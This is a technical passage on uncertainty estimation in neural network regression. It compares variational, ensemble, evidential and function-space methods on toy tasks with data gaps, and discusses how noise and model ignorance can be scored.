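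Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on two clusters in a two-dimensional input space. At 300 points along the line through the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the corresponding Gaussian process by that of the network. A correct approximation would give ratios close to 1, as HMC did for one and two layers. The standard deviations of mean-field and dropout networks were often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not help. Under a prior with smaller weights, these networks were less overconfident in the gap but even more unsure at the data, especially the deep ones.

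A poor result like this could mean that the optimiser got stuck before it found the right network. To test this, Foong and colleagues first trained two-layer networks for 50,000 steps to copy the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including the wide band in the gap. They then moved to the usual objective in stages of 10,000 steps, and finally trained on it alone for another 100,000. They had drawn the data from the same Gaussian process and fixed the noise at its true value, so the model suited the problem. The extra uncertainty in the gap still disappeared. Since the networks had already learned the wide band and training moved them away from it, this is strong evidence that the objective itself favours the narrow band.

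Farquhar and colleagues take a more favourable view of depth. They argue that multiplying independent weights creates products that depend on each other. Suppose a weight a leads to two later weights, b and c. The strengths of the two paths are ab and ac, and because they share a, their covariance is the variance of a times the means of b and c. If a has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the means are 1 and −2, the covariance is −0.5, even though all three weights are independent. For networks without activation functions, they prove that three layers of weights are enough to make every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices correlated, but not that these networks can produce every pattern of correlations.

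They also produced a counterexample on a one-dimensional task. The curve was sin(4(x − 4.3)) with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The data were 750 points between −2 and −1.4 and 750 between 1 and 1.8. A mean-field network with one hidden layer of 100 units showed no extra uncertainty in the gap. With three hidden layers, the uncertainty band widened there, but less than under HMC.

This plot comes from a single training run at a "temperature" of 65. The temperature sets the balance between the prior and the data, and the ordinary objective uses a temperature of 1. Farquhar and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 to find a good balance. They use the plot only to refute the claim that the uncertainty of trained deep mean-field networks never widens in the gap, and it does refute that claim. It is weak evidence about standard mean-field inference, because at a temperature of 65 training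 no longer targets the posterior of the stated model. Foong and colleagues did not consider such adjustments, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

An older result with dropout fits the same pattern. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a dropout network with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units filled in missing stretches of a roughly 200-point record of the sun's brightness. *Uncertainty Quality* reports that the network's uncertainty band widened over those stretches but "considerably" underestimated the uncertainty compared with a Gaussian process. Checking only whether the band widened would have missed this problem. In a 2025 test by Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout band did not widen at all.

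The disagreement is about larger networks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that mean-field inference does not do particularly well on small regression tasks, but they object to generalizing from those tasks to deep learning. They note that the one-layer bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. For a point inside a ten-dimensional box, the bound is the sum of the variances at 1,024 corners, which rules out very little. They also fitted Gaussians to HMC samples from classification networks of about 1,000 weights and found that ignoring correlations mattered much less in deep networks than in shallow ones. However, the HMC samples are less reliable at the greatest depths. Their accuracy for ReLU networks fell from 99 percent with one hidden layer to 75 percent with ten.

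Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, examined weight correlations in HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published for large image and text classifiers. Many layers had nearly uncorrelated weights, but some of the middle and later layers of the image networks had clear correlations. These correlations are around one peak of the posterior, so they give little direct evidence about the width of the uncertainty band between two groups of points.

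One experiment on real data suggests that both sides are partly right. On the ship-propulsion data, the Gaussian process had cut the test error to a third by choosing its own measurements, and Foong and colleagues let mean-field networks do the same. With one hidden layer, the test error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for randomly chosen points. The network chose no points from whole clusters near the centre of the data and kept sampling the outside, as the theorem would suggest. With four hidden layers, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for random choice, so the deeper network's uncertainty no longer made the choices worse than random but didn't make them usefully better.

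On a one-dimensional toy task, a one-layer mean-field or dropout network with ReLU units can be expected to fail to become unsure in a gap around zero, however it is tuned. A deeper network's uncertainty may widen somewhat in the gap. Reports of this widening should include the temperature, the number of runs and the width of an HMC or Gaussian process band for comparison.

### Random weights in the last layer only

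The uncertainty of the ReLU network with fixed input weights and an exact posterior for its output weights did widen in the gap, which suggests an alternative that takes less computation. A neural linear model is an ordinary network whose last layer is replaced, after training, with Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features. The regression has an exact posterior that includes all the correlations between its weights, and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of features rather than the cube of the number of weights in the whole network.

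Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, found that standard training rarely produces features that allow a wide uncertainty band in the gap. With a strong penalty on the weights, curves drawn from the prior did not vary where data were missing, so the posterior could not vary there either. Without the penalty, the result depended on the random initial weights, and most runs failed. Training the features to maximise the likelihood averaged over the last-layer weights did no better. In ReLU networks without a penalty, training can also keep increasing this averaged likelihood by making all the features larger.

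The triangle example shows why features matter so much, because the triangle needs units that switch on inside the gap or at its edges. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and none of them switches on inside the gap, every combination of its features is a straight line there. The variance of a random straight line is convex, so the uncertainty band cannot peak in the gap, even with exact inference. A penalty on large weights removes bends that the data do not require, and the gap contains no data that would require one.

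Thakur and colleagues therefore changed how the features are trained. Their method attaches several temporary output layers to the same features and trains them to fit the data but extrapolate differently from one another, which forces the features to include shapes that differ in the gap. It then removes the temporary layers and runs the exact regression as before. On synthetic and real data, the resulting models reliably identified regions with few points. However, the training objective rewards disagreement away from the data, so a wide band in the gap is partly a result of that objective.

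### Working with functions directly

Function-space methods also avoid assuming that the weights are independent, because they place the prior on curves and approximate the posterior over curves rather than weights. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, used a Gaussian process as the prior. In their approximate posterior, the mean curve comes from a neural network and the variance comes from a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data through a small number of reference inputs.

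Training balances the fit to the data against the distance from the prior, as in ordinary variational inference, but Wild and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions over functions can be infinite even when both are sensible choices. The Wasserstein distance between Gaussian distributions is always finite and has a known formula, which they approximated from the training inputs.

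In tests with 30 reference inputs on one-dimensional curves with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainty band widened wherever observations were missing. The lack of in-between uncertainty described by Foong and colleagues reportedly did not occur in a two-dimensional example.

The formula for the variance explains this. The reference inputs are a subset of the training inputs, so none lies in the gap. Far from the reference inputs, the covariance with each of them approaches zero, and the variance returns to its prior value. "Far" is relative to the kernel's length-scale, so a longer length-scale would narrow the band in the gap, as it did in the example with two measurements. The neural network provides only the mean, so it doesn't affect the band's width. A function-space method of this kind passes the gap test because someone chose a kernel that passes it, and a plot of its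 band mainly tests that choice.

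## Do ensembles and evidential networks draw the right bands for the right reason?

An ensemble's band widens in a gap for roughly the right reason, because the data don't determine the curve there and separately trained networks fit different ones. But how much it widens depends on the networks' starting weights and design as well as on the data. An evidential network can produce a good total band on the cubic task and still divide it wrongly between noise and ignorance, because fitting the data determines only the total.

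### Five networks in a gap

The members of a deep ensemble are usually maximum-likelihood Gaussian networks, so each one outputs a mean and a variance at every input. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. They average the members' Gaussians with equal weights. The variance of this mixture is

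total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

This is the law of total variance again, with a few trained networks in place of draws from a posterior.

Suppose five networks, trained on the cubic with a gap, predict −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 at x = 0, and each outputs a noise variance of 9. The ensemble's total variance is the mean noise variance, 9, plus the variance of the predictions, 40/5 = 8, which gives 17. A band of three standard deviations therefore extends 12.4 units each way, compared with 9 from the noise variance alone.

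Five networks give only a rough estimate of a spread. Dividing by 5 instead of 4 makes the ignorance term a fifth too small on average, and its square root typically varies by about 35 percent from one set of five networks to another. Another five networks could easily have given 4 or 14 instead of 8.

In the gap, the noise term has the same weakness as it had for a single Gaussian network, because it averages five predicted variances that no data constrain. If all five networks predicted a mean of 0 and a variance of 17, the total band would look the same, but all of it would count as noise.

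### The four panels

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried the method on the original 20-point cubic, with the same network as in 2015. Their figure has four panels, each with the true curve, the data and a band of three standard deviations:

- five networks trained on squared error, with the variance of their predictions as the band
- one Gaussian network trained on the negative log-likelihood
- one such network with adversarial training added
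- five such networks as an ensemble

Adversarial training adds a copy of each training point, with the input moved a small step in the direction that increases the loss and the output unchanged. This is meant to smooth the predictions. The recommended step is 1 percent of the input range, or up to 0.08 on the cubic. The curve is so steep near x = 4 that this step changes its height by more than 3 units, so the copies add an error there as large as the noise. The researchers called adversarial training optional, and later descriptions of deep ensembles often omit it.

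They judged by eye from the figure that learning the variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of predictions from networks trained on squared error, and that combining five networks helped further, especially far from the training points.

The first comparison is less informative than it looks. The other three panels include a learned noise variance, but the spread of the five squared-error networks has no noise term, so its band describes only the underlying curve. The data have a noise variance of 9, and a band that omits it will look too narrow around the noisy points. Adding a constant noise estimate from held-out residuals would have made the comparison fairer.

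The second conclusion is more convincing because it compares bands of the same kind. But these data have no deliberate gap, so "far from the training points" means outside their range. The figure also has no exact posterior to show how wide the band should be.

### What random starts measure

All the ensemble members train on the same data with the same loss. They differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they process the points. These differences shape each network's curve in the gap, where no training points contribute to the loss.

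Such runs can agree even when the data leave several curves plausible. Suppose each member were a cubic polynomial instead of a network. Squared error then has a single lowest point, so five runs from different starts all end at the same curve, and the ensemble's spread is zero everywhere. For the 20 points with a gap, the exact standard deviation of that curve was 1.77 at x = 0. The ensemble misses all of this uncertainty because it comes entirely from the noise in the data, not from the training.

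*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic uncertainty into procedural variability, which comes from the training procedure, and data variability, which comes from the particular sample of training data. A plain ensemble measures only procedural variability.

The bootstrap is one way to include variation due to the training data. It trains each ensemble member on points drawn at random from the dataset with replacement. On average, a resample of 20 points contains only about 13 distinct ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their results worse, and recommended training every member on all the data.

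*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers an explanation for why ensembles work well despite leaving out data variability. Jain and Bates gave the training points random weights, without dropping any, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. They then split the total epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the random starts. In their classification experiments, the random starts usually accounted for the larger part, which an ordinary ensemble captured.

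This result may not carry over to toy regression. Training a classifier with many weights can produce many different solutions, while a 20-point dataset with a noise standard deviation of 3 can change considerably from one draw to the next. Jain and Bates's introductory example is a two-parameter logistic regression, where reweighting the data closely reproduced the Bayesian answer. A plain ensemble would show essentially no disagreement there, for the same reason as an ensemble of cubic polynomials.

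Network design also matters, especially outside the training range. ReLU networks eventually extrapolate in straight lines. If five of them leave the training range at x = 4 with roughly the slope of the true cubic, they all predict about 160 at x = 6, where the true value is 216. Tanh networks level off instead, so they may agree on an even lower value. In both cases the members share the error because they share a design, so the spread of their predictions does not reflect it.

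### When the members agree and are wrong

An identity for squared error shows exactly what disagreement leaves out. *FFR* (2026), which proposes a way of training each layer of a network separately, uses it to justify reading disagreement as ignorance. For any set of predictions and any true value,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of the members

In the example with five networks, the true cubic has height 0 at x = 0. The members' average prediction is exactly right, and their average squared error and variance are both 8. If every prediction were 6 higher, the average prediction would have a squared error of 36 and the members' average squared error would be 44, but the variance would still be 8. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, but it does not measure an error that all of them share.

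Networks that are too small for the task share errors even where data are plentiful. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) compared uncertainty methods on a simple regression problem with networks of several sizes. Inside the training range, a learned variance reliably reflected the errors, but ensembles and other methods based on uncertainty in the weights did not. The learned variance reflects these errors because the best variance for a Gaussian network includes the squared error of its predicted mean.

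An ensemble of Gaussian networks can predict the correct total variance but divide it wrongly between noise and ignorance. If all five members miss the curve by the same 4 units at a well-sampled input, each should add 16 to its noise variance, and the plot will show no ignorance there because their means agree.

### Adding a random function to each member

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argued that ensembles cannot express uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. If every measurement so far has been zero, resampling does not help, because every resampled dataset is also all zeros, and the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere.

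Their remedy gives each member a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one, and training fits the sum to a noisy or resampled copy of the data. Where there are data, the trainable network has to compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. In a gap, no data force it to compensate, so the different fixed networks keep the members' predictions apart.

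For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior. The case of a single unknown height shows why. Let its prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose there is one measurement y with noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Each member draws a height p from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance 1 to the measurement to get y′, and then finds the correction a that minimises

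(y′ − p − a)² + a²

The solution is a = (y′ − p)/2, so the member predicts p + a = (y′ + p)/2. Over many members, this prediction has the correct mean, y/2, and the correct variance, (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Removing either the random heights or the fresh noise would reduce the variance to 1/4. A plain ensemble has neither, so its variance would be 0.

The proof does not extend to neural networks, where the method is a plausible approximation of the exact calculation. The method also makes the prior explicit. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) multiplies the fixed functions by an adjustable scale, and a larger scale gives more uncertainty. The user therefore partly chooses the width of the band in a gap, as with a Gaussian process's length-scale.

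*The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that the fixed functions were crucial for improving on plain ensembles at predicting several outputs jointly. However, the experimenters drew those functions from the same process that generated the data, and nobody can match the prior to the data that well on a toy task with an arbitrary curve.

### Four outputs from one network

Evidential regression is meant to estimate both uncertainties with a single network, which avoids training and running several. On the Boston house-price data, Amini and colleagues measured 0.85 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.35 for an ensemble of five networks.

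The evidential network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means μ and variances σ²:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β),  μ ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/ν)

The inverse-gamma distribution is a standard choice for an unknown variance. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties, both expressed as variances, are

noise = β/(α − 1),  ignorance = β/(ν(α − 1))

So ignorance is the noise divided by ν. We can think of ν as a number of imaginary measurements, because the average of ν measurements has a variance of σ²/ν. An output of ν = 100 represents as much uncertainty about the mean as would remain after 100 measurements at that input. Amini and colleagues call such counts evidence, which gives the method its name.

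Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the next measurement, and training minimises its negative log-likelihood. The researchers add a penalty,

λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

where the user chooses λ. It is large when the network reports much evidence for a prediction that turns out to be wrong. With λ = 0 they found the network overconfident, and with a very large λ it exaggerated its uncertainty.

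"Deep Evidential Regression" first supports its method with a plot of the cubic. The plot compares evidential networks with and without the penalty to two baselines, a maximum-likelihood Gaussian network for noise and an ensemble for ignorance. The paper reports that all the noise estimates were accurate inside the training range and that the evidential network's ignorance estimate grew appropriately outside it.

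The penalty, like the rest of the loss, is computed only at training points. No term rewards a small ν in a gap or beyond the data, so something else must have made the epistemic uncertainty grow there.

### One total, many divisions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that the likelihood cannot determine all four of the network's outputs. The t-distribution's three parameters are its centre γ, its degrees of freedom 2α, and its squared width β(1 + ν)/(να). The outputs β and ν affect the fit only through that width, so lowering ν and adjusting β to keep the width fixed leaves the likelihood unchanged.

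With α = 3 and the total variance of 17 from the ensemble example, all three rows in this table describe the same t-distribution, so no amount of data at that input could distinguish them.

| ν | β | Noise variance | Ignorance variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 1.125 | 18 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.0625 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 17 |

A plot of the total band would look the same for all three rows. But someone deciding where to measure next would see almost no reason to measure at this input in the first row and a very good reason in the last.

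The penalty does favour some rows over others, but not on the basis of the data. It contains 2ν, so among equally good fits it is lowest when ν is close to zero. With α fixed, β must then also approach zero, which shifts the whole total from noise to ignorance. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would attribute well-measured noise almost entirely to ignorance.

### Fifty runs on the cubic

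Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 1,000 points between −4 and 4, a noise standard deviation of 3 and a shallow network, which they trained 50 times from different random starts. The results varied somewhat but resembled the original ones, with high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range.

The predicted standard deviation of the noise peaked at about 0.7, far below the true value of 3 at every input. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the noise level, but its noise estimate did not reflect it.

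The other outputs show how large the mistake was. Inside the training range, α was near 2, so a width of 3 corresponds to a total variance of about 18. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 accounts for only 0.5 of this, which leaves a standard deviation of about 4.2 due to ignorance. Fitting a cubic polynomial to the same 1,000 points would leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.2 about the curve.

Meinert and colleagues traced why the reported ignorance still rises outside the data to the speed of training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, |y − γ|, so ν falls fastest where the network fits worst. Most of this fall happens in the first passes through the data, when the errors are largest. Training then finds the right total width, and ν drifts only slowly towards 0 because the errors have become small. The final value of ν therefore mostly reflects how long the network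 took to learn each region.

The cubic happens to suit this mechanism. An untrained network outputs values near zero, so its initial error is about 1 at x = 1 and 64 at x = 4. The push on ν is therefore strongest at the ends of the training range, and a smooth network will tend to continue this trend beyond it, where the plot is supposed to show more ignorance.

A gap in the middle could have the opposite result. In Gurevich and Stuke's version of the cubic, the initial errors are about 8 at the edges of the gap and 64 at the outer ends. If the trend continued inwards, the network's estimate of its ignorance would be lowest in the gap. This is a prediction from the mechanism, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to test evidential networks on a gap as well as on extrapolation.

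An earlier experiment with two outputs gives some evidence on the other side. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) trained 100 networks on data that became sparse in the middle of the input range, and on average ν fell clearly towards the middle, as it should. Some networks did not show this pattern, and it depended on the size of the dataset. Fewer points led to serious overfitting, while many more points made ν large everywhere. That increase in ν is at least in the right direction, because the predictions in the middle had also become accurate.

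### Repairs

Meinert and colleagues proposed using the same outputs differently, with the width of the t-distribution as the noise estimate and 1/√ν as the ignorance estimate. In the table above, the new noise estimate is 3.37 in every row, so it no longer depends on the arbitrary division. The ignorance estimate still does, ranging from 0.25 to 4. It also has no units, so it can rank inputs but cannot supply the width of a band.

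They also changed the loss. One problem with the original penalty is that noisy measurements produce large errors even when the curve is right, so noise leaks into the ignorance estimate. Dividing each error by the predicted width corrects for this. Their simplest version drops α and replaces the t-distribution with a Gaussian of variance s² = β/ν:

log s² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)²/s²

The test function was a flat line with one very narrow spike, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the spike and 0.1 to the right. The network could not fit the spike, so its epistemic uncertainty should rise equally on both sides of it. With the original loss, the difference in noise made the rise lopsided, while the new loss made it symmetric. On the cubic, the new loss gave plots similar to those from the original loss, but they varied more between runs.

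For any fixed s², the new loss is still lowest at ν = 0, so the ignorance estimate still depends on when training stops. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fundamentally fix the method and recommend treating it as a heuristic and checking its results carefully. They still consider it useful when a high value only has to trigger a fallback, such as human review.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, worked on a different fault, in which the network reports very high uncertainty and can hardly learn to lower it. The network has to keep α above 1, so it computes α as 1 + log(1 + eᶻ) from an unrestricted output z. When α is very close to 1, changing z barely changes α. At z = −5, for instance, α is 1.007 and the gradient with respect to z is only 0.7 percent of the gradient with respect to α.

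To fix this, they add a loss term whose gradient with respect to z always equals the size of the error, so training can raise α again. When they started networks in the problematic state on the cubic, only the version with the extra term produced a band that matched the actual errors. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends this work to a family of models meant to learn from every training example.

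These repairs make training more dependable, but checking that the band covers the errors again tests only the total uncertainty. The extra term also pushes α up where the error is large, while Amini and colleagues' penalty pushes it down there. The network's uncertainty estimate therefore depends partly on the balance between two settings that the user chooses.

### Does the reported ignorance shrink with more data?

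Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to a broad class of evidential methods. To judge the ignorance these methods report, they defined a reference distribution, which consists of the predictions at x from many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. They do not present it as the only correct measure of ignorance, and a plain ensemble, which trains every network on the same data, would not reproduce it exactly either.

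Amini and colleagues average over the possible means and variances before computing the loss, which leaves the solution undetermined. Other methods compute the loss for each possible mean and variance and then average. One of the best solutions then puts all the probability on a single mean and variance, leaving no uncertainty about either, even with very little data.

Adding a penalty prevents both outcomes, but Jürgens and colleagues showed that a common type of penalty amounts to an "uncertainty budget", which fixes the total ignorance reported over all the training points at a level that depends on λ. The user picks λ and therefore also chooses that total.

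They repeated the cubic experiment with 100, 500 and 1,000 points, and estimated the reference distribution from 100 new datasets for each size. The evidential networks' mean predictions were close to the reference, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were not. The experiment used a more general penalty than the original one, and the figure shows only one run with the type of loss that Amini and colleagues use. The results are therefore better evidence about the general approach than about the exact 2020 method.

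Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reached a similar conclusion, mainly for classification. They proved that many evidential losses train the network towards a fixed target, which resembles the posterior after a number of observations determined by the loss settings, not the size of the dataset. The estimated ignorance therefore stays the same even with unlimited data, although by definition more data in the right place should reduce it.

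Evidential methods still often recognise unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues argue that these methods are better understood as detectors of such inputs, related to energy-based models, which score how typical an input is. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the methods probably do well because the task only requires higher uncertainty values for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, which is possible even when every value is wrong.

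Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on resampled data and then teaching a single evidential network to reproduce their spread. Its epistemic uncertainty then comes from actual disagreement between models. Prediction still takes one pass, but training is no longer faster than training an ensemble.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, offer the most developed reply. They show that evidential classification can be understood as generalised Bayesian updating, in which the network outputs the number of observations to add to a prior. But they accept that the method uses a single setting of the weights, does not represent uncertainty about them, and gives an uncertainty that need not vanish with more data. Their account justifies the formulas under a different interpretation, which they call distributional uncertainty, but does not support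 the original claim that the output measures what the model has yet to learn.

Recent papers that use evidential learning tend to make similar concessions. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies it to search-engine data while citing the proofs against it, and relies on a penalty and early stopping to keep the uncertainty from collapsing. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, describes its evidential outputs as possibly useful heuristics, not exact posterior uncertainties. Yet it uses only the ignorance estimate to set how strongly prior assumptions shape the image. That use depends on how the uncertainty is divided between noise and ignorance, which fitting the data does not determine.

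### Newer single-pass methods

Evidential regression is one of many attempts to approach the quality of an ensemble with the compute of one network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, sorts them by where the uncertainty comes from. Some have several output layers on a shared network and compare their predictions. Some sample only the last layer's weights. Others calculate the uncertainty directly from one pass, without sampling. The first two approaches still produce multiple predictions that can disagree in a gap if the shared layers allow it, as the neural linear models showed.

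*FFR* estimates ignorance from disagreement within one network. Each layer learns to predict the output on its own, so a single pass gives one prediction per layer, and the spread of these predictions is the estimate. *FFR* treats this spread as a signal, not a calibrated variance. Because each layer uses the previous layer's output, the predictions are probably less independent than those of separate networks and more likely to share errors.

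*CUPID* (2026) adds a module just before the last layer of an existing regression network to estimate both uncertainties. One of its toy datasets is a sine wave whose noise is lower in the middle of the range than on either side. The curve also jumps by 0.4 where the noise changes, so a network that smooths over the jump will have extra error there.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* uses a network that predicts the output's size and direction separately. A true direction always has length 1, so the method treats any deviation from that length as uncertainty and does not try to separate noise from ignorance. For a single output y, it uses the pair (y, y), which has only two possible directions, one for positive outputs and one for negative. Where both signs occur at the same input, the best prediction is an average of these two opposite directions, which has length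 less than 1.

This works on the cubic in the method's paper. At x = 2 the mean is 8 and the noise standard deviation is 20, so about a third of the outputs are negative. On the standard cubic, the mean at x = 3 is 27 and the noise standard deviation is 3. Practically every output there is positive and has the same direction, so a well-trained network should predict a length of 1. By this reasoning the method would estimate almost no noise, and the standard task would be a harder test for it than the one in the paper.

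*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives one network an extra random input, called an index, and measures how much the prediction changes with it. Each index value acts like a member of an ensemble. If the network can represent the true process and training finds the correct weights as data accumulate, the predictions for different index values provably converge and the measured ignorance disappears. Evidential losses lack this property. But the theorem covers only the limit of unlimited data. In a gap in a dataset of 20 points, the predictions can differ with the index, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they differ by the right amount.

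## Can the two uncertainties be scored against a known truth?

An experimenter can score a noise estimate against the known noise level, but scoring model ignorance also requires a stated prior over curves. Many papers skip that step and score the whole prediction, usually by its average log-likelihood on test points. This score can rank an overconfident method above a correct one.

### How a lucky mean wins

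Yao and colleagues showed the problem on their flattened cubic, where no training points lie between −1 and 1. HMC and probabilistic backpropagation predicted the same mean curve, but probabilistic backpropagation had a far narrower uncertainty band in the gap, too narrow for the model and prior that both methods shared. Yet it had the better average log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC, over test points spaced evenly from −4 to 4.

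The predicted mean landed close to the truth in the gap because the true curve is almost flat there, and so is a smooth curve that joins the data on either side. Suppose both methods predict a height of 0 at x = 0, where the true height is also 0. The narrow band has a standard deviation of 0.5, which comes from noise alone. The wide band has a standard deviation of 1.5 because it adds an ignorance variance of 2 to the noise variance of 0.25. At its centre, a Gaussian with standard deviation s has a log density of −log(s√(2π)), which is −0.23 for the narrow band and −1.32 for the wide one.

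If the true curve had passed through a height of 2 instead, the narrow band would have scored −8.23 and the wide one −2.21. Averaged over all the heights this posterior allows, the narrow band scores −4.23 and the wide one −1.77. The wide band is therefore the better prediction given the data, although it scores worse on the curve used in the test.

Adding test points would not make the result depend less on luck, because all the points in the gap, which covers a quarter of the test range, follow the same curve.

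The log-likelihood is still sound for its own purpose because it is a proper score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* defines a proper score as one where, on average over the noise, no prediction can beat the true distribution of the outputs. In the gap, that distribution is a band around the true curve, as wide as the noise, and it includes no uncertainty about the curve itself. A method that predicts this band by luck therefore gets the best possible score on average.

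The reported values suggest that the test outputs contained no noise, or less than the recipe implies. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect model would average −0.73 on noisy outputs. On noise-free outputs, a prediction centered on the true curve with that same standard deviation would score −0.23, so probabilistic backpropagation's score would be close to the best possible with the correct noise level.

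### Coverage and width

On the second task, whose curve suits the prior better, a correct posterior should also predict well. Yao and colleagues also scored the methods on this task by interval coverage and interval width. Coverage is the share of test outputs that fall inside the predicted intervals, which should be about 95 percent for 95 percent intervals. Width is the average distance between an interval's two ends. Neither measure is enough alone, since wide enough intervals would cover every test output.

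The table gives their results for six of the methods. Stochastic-gradient HMC is a version of HMC that estimates gradients from small batches of data.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Typical error of the mean | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.40 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 86% | 2.62 | 1.18 | −1.27 |
| Ensemble | 84% | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.65 |
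| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 1.64 | 1.45 | −5.99 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 46% | 1.67 | 2.33 | −41.12 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 32% | 0.81 | 2.92 | −106.78 |

HMC covered 86 percent of the points and mean-field inference only 46 percent, although their intervals were almost equally wide on average. The mean-field intervals missed more points because they were centered on a much less accurate curve. Probabilistic backpropagation, which had looked best on the cubic, came last. Noise alone accounts for an interval width of 0.78 here, so its width of 0.81 includes almost no allowance for uncertainty about the function anywhere.

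The log-likelihoods still do not rank the methods by how closely they match HMC. Stochastic-gradient HMC scored better than HMC itself, and dropout scored better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble had much better coverage and a smaller error. A few badly missed points can dominate the average log-likelihood, because an output ten standard deviations from the mean lowers the log-likelihood of that point by 50 units.

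A single coverage figure also combines the data regions with the gap, the nearly empty middle interval that makes up a third of the test range. If HMC covered 95 percent of the points outside the gap, it covered only about 68 percent inside it. Mean-field inference must also have missed many points outside the gap, because its total coverage was 46 percent. Even if its intervals missed every test point in the gap, they must have missed about 31 percent of the points elsewhere. Separate coverage figures for the gap and the data regions would show where each method's intervals fail, and would take no extra computation.

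### Scoring the noise

The experimenter can compare the estimated noise with the true noise at every input where there are data, but the score depends on the scale used. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.05 in a quiet stretch and 0.25 in a noisy one. If the score is the squared difference between variances, an estimate of 0.10 in the quiet stretch, twice the truth, gives a slightly smaller error than an estimate of 0.265 in the noisy one, which is only 6 percent too high. Comparing the logarithms of the variances avoids this because it treats equal ratios as equal errors.

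One test changes the noise level and keeps everything else fixed. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, ran it on a pair of networks. The first network turns random numbers into weights for the second, a diffusion model, which generates possible outputs by removing noise step by step. Different random numbers give different weights, so the pair works like an ensemble. They trained the pair on 500 points from a sine wave with added noise. For noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64.

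Chan and colleagues call this a close match, which is true for the largest noise. But the smallest variance was estimated at twice its true value, so the standard deviation is 41 percent too high. Errors in the fitted curve may explain part of this overestimate, as they did for maximum-likelihood Gaussian networks.

In the tests by Nevin and colleagues, deep ensembles met the calibration standard in 7 of 12 experiments. Evidential networks met it in only 2, even with the corrected noise formula from Meinert and colleagues. Most of the evidential estimates were too high at the lowest noise level and too low at the two higher ones.

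Noisy Sine, the benchmark with alternating quiet, noisy and empty stretches, has a separate measure for each part of the task. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* uses it to compare 27 activation functions in a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 50 units, sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC. For most functions, the mean squared error of the noise estimate was between 0.0024 and 0.0035. If this error is for standard deviations, the estimates were typically off by 0.05 to 0.06, which is about as large as the noise itself in the quiet stretches.

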